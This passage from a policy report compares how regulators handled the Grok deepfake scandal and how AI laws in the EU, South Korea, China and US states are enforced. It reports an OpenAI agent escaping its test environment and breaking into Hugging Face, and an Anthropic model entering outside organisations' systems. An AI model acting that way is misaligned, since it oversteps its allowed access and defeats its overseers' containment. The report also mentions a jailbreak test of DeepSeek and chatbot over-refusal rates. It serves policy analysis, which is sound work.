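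Ofcom then had to follow a long procedure of gathering evidence, issuing a provisional decision and hearing the company's response before it could make a final decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but needs a court order to block a service, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). An Ofcom director told a parliamentary committee that blocking through the courts is not particularly fast. The letter *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026) suggests a new power to issue interim orders to providers in urgent cases. Such an order could require X to switch off image editing but leave the rest of Grok running, a narrower measure than any of the three Asian blocks.

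On 3 February Britain's Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for the investigation into X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* (2026). Ofcom is therefore examining Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app, where Wired had found far more graphic material. Indonesia's ministry did not face this limit because it blocked the chatbot itself.

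But Ofcom collected better evidence than the Asian authorities are known to have collected. It scheduled tests of X and Grok for February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). It also found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and the company fixed this at once. Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the fix is evidence that an investigation can improve a platform, but not that this one stopped the deepfakes.

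The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reported the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X was already legally required to do so before the scandal. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The binding duty to assess risks had evidently produced documents but no safeguards, much as voluntary principles often do. Vergnolle also notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators hard to relax enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

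In the United States, three teenage victims from Tennessee sued xAI in California in March for damages and an order to stop Grok from producing such images. If they win, they will get compensation, which none of the Southeast Asian blocks provided.

### How far the comparison goes

The episode is unusually useful for comparing legal regimes because very different ones dealt with the same product within a few weeks. Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice, while Britain had not reached a provisional finding nine months after opening its case. Broad administrative powers led to action much faster than a detailed online safety statute, although the statute allows far larger penalties than any the three Asian governments imposed.

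The European cases may have a more lasting effect than the blocks, even if they take longer. A block is a precaution that a government can quickly reverse. A finding by Ofcom or the Commission would include evidence and reasons, might carry a fine, and could shape how other companies launch products.

It is also impossible to tell which government's action led X to change Grok. Before X announced its main restriction on 14 January, two countries had blocked the chatbot and Britain had opened its investigation. California opened one the same day. Advertisers, app stores and embarrassment may also have influenced the decision. Users in countries that had taken no action benefited from the same update.

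The episode suggests that a country can act against a dangerous AI product without an AI statute, provided that existing law already prohibits what it produces. Indonesia did not need its draft AI regulations to block Grok, and Malaysia did not need its planned AI bill. The pressure on the company in Southeast Asia came from laws not specific to AI, and no voluntary AI guide visibly influenced its behaviour.

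A later case in Europe shows that a specific AI rule also needs enforcement. The EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites were still online that day, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites will probably be harder to deal with than Grok, because X has advertisers and a famous owner, whereas an obscure site can reopen under another name.

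### The same powers and lawful speech

The power to block a chatbot over abusive images also lets officials block one over political answers. Malaysia's Section 233 covers "grossly offensive" content, a phrase that a minister could apply to satire. Indonesia's rules for electronic system operators are even broader. In July 2022, the ministry used them to block the payment service PayPal and the games shop Steam for failing to register, rather than for harming users.

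The case against Grok was strong because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere and nobody could defend them as opinion. The next case may be less clear. Britain requires a court to find a block appropriate and proportionate, which delays help for victims of deepfakes but would also slow a government that wanted to silence a critic. As a compromise, a regulator could block a service immediately for a week or two, and a judge would have to approve any extension. Of the three January blocks, all but the Philippine one would have needed a judge's approval under this rule or come close to needing it.

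### Harms that nobody can screenshot

Officials could act within days because the evidence was public. Anyone could see Grok's images on X, and each image was wrong in itself. A biased loan decision leaves no such evidence. In the earlier example of the Indonesian bank, a trader who is wrongly turned down sees only one refusal, which looks the same as a justified one, and the communications ministry has no routine access to the bank's records.

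Blocking would be the wrong remedy even if the ministry found out. The software runs inside the bank, so there is no public website to cut off, and switching it off would delay loans for the other applicants. The traders would need a supervisor who could inspect the records and order the bank to correct the software and reconsider old refusals. The same applies to a hospital program that misses tumours more often in one group of patients than in another. A chatbot's bad medical advice is an intermediate case, because the conversation is private but a patient can save and publish it.

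The Grok episode may also distort governments' priorities, because blocking a notorious chatbot gets a minister worldwide coverage within a day, while a banking inspector who spends six months on a scoring model gets none. If governments judge their AI enforcement by the number of services they have blocked, they will put most of their effort into harms that journalists have already found.

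## Comparison with binding AI laws elsewhere

Binding AI laws in the EU, South Korea, China and the United States have so far had a much clearer effect on what companies document and disclose than on how their systems treat people. The EU's rules for lenders and hospitals do not apply until December 2027 or later, South Korea is not yet imposing fines, and the US state laws mostly concern catastrophes. China comes closest to regulating behaviour directly, because public chatbots there must pass a test before launch, but much of that test concerns politics.

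### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its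 training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

These duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail. For example, it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. A company that signs the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The EU therefore relies on soft law too, but a company that rejects the code must still satisfy the regulator another way.

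The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The European Commission's AI Office has a small staff for this work. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

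### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September, a spokesman for the Commission warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

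The hardest case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

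Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies but had not opened either. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes during a test. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

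The case shows that a legal power is useful in practice, because the office could insist on answers when the voluntary documents fell short. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because neither company's answers are public and outsiders cannot tell whether the questions led to better containment. The incidents also happened in testing, and the Act's incident reporting did not reveal them. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

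The United States has no federal AI statute, but in October its Federal Trade Commission, which enforces general consumer protection and competition law, subpoenaed the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for records on safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). General law therefore let a capable agency take much the same first step as the AI Act allows.

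### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The traders in the earlier loan example would gain most from a different part of the AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect and postponed them:

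- **2 December 2027:** stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.
- **2 August 2028:** systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) cites delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. The Omnibus also softened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

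The EU's rules on credit scoring will be stricter than Vietnam's. A Vietnamese bank can take its scoring software off the high-risk list by having a loan officer decide every case, but a European bank cannot, because the AI Act treats every listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk. The European bank will also have to assess the software's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it and notify a regulator of the results. The European Commission is collecting comments on the template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. In the meantime, a refused applicant can use the EU's data protection law to contest a fully automated decision.

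The Omnibus did speed up one protection, the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem. A company therefore has to show that its filters work, and cannot comply just by filing a risk report, as X did before the Grok scandal.

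Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users that they are AI. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put machine-readable marks in their output, though systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A researcher could test compliance cheaply by generating the same picture with twenty products and checking each image for the mark.

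### South Korea: duties without fines for now

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI and must label generated content. High-impact AI includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Companies offering these systems must manage risks, arrange human supervision and, where technically possible, explain the main criteria behind a result. Large foreign companies must have a representative in the country.

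South Korea's science ministry supervises the AI Basic Act and can order a company to correct a violation. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that Amazon's cloud business praised this emphasis on guidance as a model for other countries. Amazon has an interest in this approach because it is one of the companies that would otherwise face the fines.

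The ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. This is a rare record of how companies respond to a new AI law. They were evidently trying to work out what they had to do, a start on the second of the four steps from rule to safety. But they were still confused about labels and about what counts as high-impact AI, even after the government had issued detailed guidelines.

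In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised South Korea's AI Basic Act for leaving unclear who has which duties. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang also said the law has too little on liability and compensation for accidents caused by AI agents. Vietnam's law is stronger on this point because it makes deployers of high-risk systems pay compensation even if they followed the rules.

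South Korea also still uses soft law. In August the government announced ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines, and promised checklists for particular industries. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that experts called the principles a declaration of values with no legal force. Much the same criticism applies to the ASEAN Guide.

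### China: a test before launch

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, services must also label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

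The technical standard behind the assessment sets unusually precise requirements. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The last requirement limits needless refusals, which neither ASEAN guide tries to do. The fictional bank chatbot that refused 40% of harmless requests would have failed it.

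The test's content is less reassuring, because it covers political speech as well as safety. Nine of the 31 risks are forms of discrimination, and the list also includes dangerous inaccuracy in services such as medical advice. But the first eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining state power, so a chatbot can pass part of the test by refusing to discuss history.

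The test has not made Chinese models hard to misuse either. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has a national interest in such a result, and it tested downloaded copies of the model without the filters that DeepSeek may use in its own service. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a company can satisfy the standard with a model that is easy to abuse.

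China also has the longest enforcement record. The Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. Its targets included services that had not filed with the regulator and apps that digitally undress people in photographs. Removing an undressing app protects people, but the regulator published no figures on victims and did not separate these cases from those about filing or political content.

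### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have very large models and more than US$500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to US$1 million per violation.

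New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to US$1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster notes. The audits would reduce the reliance on developers' own declarations, a weakness the EU shares. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on such declarations.

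SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A scoring program that wrongly refuses 6,000 loans a year falls far below that threshold, as does a chatbot that tells one man with chest pain to wait until morning. The state laws for large models add almost no protection against the harms that most concern bank customers and patients. American borrowers get more protection from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan.

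California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and no penalty is publicly known. Under a purely voluntary system, the complaint would only have embarrassed the company. But SB 53 still lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

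### Paperwork and changed behaviour

Published safety frameworks are the easiest effect of binding laws to find. California now requires the largest developers to publish the frameworks that companies had promised at the Seoul summit, and Anthropic published one written for the law in December 2025. Anthropic already had a voluntary framework, so the law changed its legal obligations more than its practice.

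Incident reports should eventually be better evidence, because they describe what systems did. California's emergency office is due to publish its first anonymised summary from January 2027. The summary may be short, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify unless the model had deceived its own developer in a dangerous way.

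Binding rules have led some companies to change or withhold products, which affects users more than a new document does. In 2024, Meta's licence for its image-reading Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU, which Meta blamed on unpredictable regulation. Europeans avoided whatever risks the models had but did not get a safer version.

The best-documented change to a chatbot came from data protection law. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. When the service returned four weeks later, Italian users had to confirm their age, and people across Europe could object to the use of their data for training. However, asking users to confirm their own age does little to keep children out.

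As of early December 2026, neither the EU's rules on general-purpose models nor the South Korean and Californian laws appear to have led to any fines. The laws took effect too recently for this to prove that they have failed. But the case for ASEAN copying them rests mainly on their design, because their results are not yet known.

### How foreign law reaches Southeast Asia

Companies apply some safeguards only in certain countries. ChatGPT's age check applied to Italy, and X promised to restrict Grok's image editing only where the images were illegal. Users in Cambodia get such safeguards only if the country requires them or the company chooses to offer them.

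Other changes reach users everywhere, but it is unclear whether regulation caused them. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a way to keep their conversations out of its training data. OpenAI said the feature had been in preparation for months and was not a response to the Italian ban. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, but it began attaching provenance data to images in early 2024, well before the EU's labelling duty applied.

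China provides the clearest case of national rules shaping how a model behaves abroad. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeat the official line on them, even when someone outside China runs a downloaded copy. An Indonesian school that builds a history tutor on one of these models gets a tutor shaped by Chinese content rules. There seems to be no equally clear example of an AI statute that made a developer's model safer worldwide.

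Foreign law also reaches companies in the region directly. The EU's rules apply to a provider outside Europe if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. A Vietnamese firm that sorts job applications for a German employer will have to meet the high-risk duties by December 2027, although Vietnam's own law does not treat such software as high-risk. The firm may then find it cheaper to run the same tests for customers in Hanoi. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* that people in the industry expected the EU's rules to add little within South Korea because it has its own law, but advised exporters to prepare.

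Kashyap points out that banks and hospitals in Southeast Asia can also use the documentation template in the EU's code of practice when they question a supplier. A developer that has already completed the template for the EU has little reason to refuse the same information to a bank in Kuala Lumpur. However, the answers would cover the general-purpose model and probably include little about how it handles Malay, so the bank would still have to test that itself.

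### The case against binding laws

Critics of binding AI laws object first to their cost. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. At the top of that range, a bank with 200,000 loan applications a year would pay about 7 cents per application in the first year, while a small lender with 2,000 applications would pay more than €7. These estimates exclude the expense of setting up a quality management system, and according to the Omnibus, the burden has been heavier than expected. The cost argument is therefore strong for small firms and weak for large banks, which is a reason to offer help with assessments, as Vietnam does, rather than exempt everyone.

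The EU can fairly be criticised for delay, since the AI Act's rules on credit scoring will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. But soft law has not been faster in banking, where Singapore's guidelines will have taken about ten years to go from an initial set of principles to full effect. Kashyap adds that banks and hospitals remain bound by their existing licences and by consumer law while an AI law is postponed.

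A third objection is that technology changes faster than the rules. The Commission's original proposal had no duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. The dispute over whether the Act covers an agent that escapes during testing suggests that this will keep happening. But legislators can also react. After the Grok scandal broke in January 2026, Parliament approved the ban on sexual deepfake systems in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban applied from December. A statute that is easy to amend is also easy to weaken, as the same amending law did by postponing the high-risk rules.

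For Southeast Asia, weak regulators are the most serious problem. Most EU governments could not name a contact point on time, so Laos or Timor-Leste would struggle to assess surgical robots and credit models. A long statute that nobody enforces may even do harm by letting officials and customers assume that someone is checking. Voluntary guidance avoids that false assurance, but it gives someone refused a loan no one to turn to. A poorer country could instead make a few duties binding, such as human review of any refused loan on request, and have its central bank enforce them.

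### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who must do what | Applies from | Who checks, and largest penalty | Action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Nobody has a duty; the guides advise companies and policymakers | Guides from 2024 and 2025 | Nobody; no penalty | None possible |
| Singapore | Financial firms should manage AI risks; all companies must follow existing law | AI guidelines for finance: October 2027 and October 2028 | Financial regulator; limits on business and higher capital requirements | Reviews of banks; no known penalty over AI risk management |
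| Vietnam | Providers and deployers of 46 listed systems must assess and oversee them; chatbots must identify themselves | March 2026; most existing systems by March or September 2027 | Ministries, and outside certifiers for some systems; main fines not yet set | No known fine or suspension |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers must document models; the most advanced need risk controls | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office; 3% of turnover or €15 million | Requests to more than 30 companies; no formal investigation |
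| EU, high-risk systems | Providers must test and document; deployers must oversee | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Mainly national authorities; 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not yet applicable |
| South Korea | Companies must label AI content and manage high-impact systems | January 2026 | Science ministry; 30 million won | Guidance only; fines on hold |
| China | Providers of public generative AI must test, file and label | August 2023; labels since September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration; suspension, and fines under other laws | Hundreds of services filed; action against more than 3,500 products in 2025 |
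| California | Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents | January 2026 | Attorney general; US$1 million per violation | One public allegation; no known penalty |
| New York and Illinois | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Start of 2027 | State authorities, and outside auditors in Illinois from 2028; US$1 million for a first violation in New York | Not yet in force |
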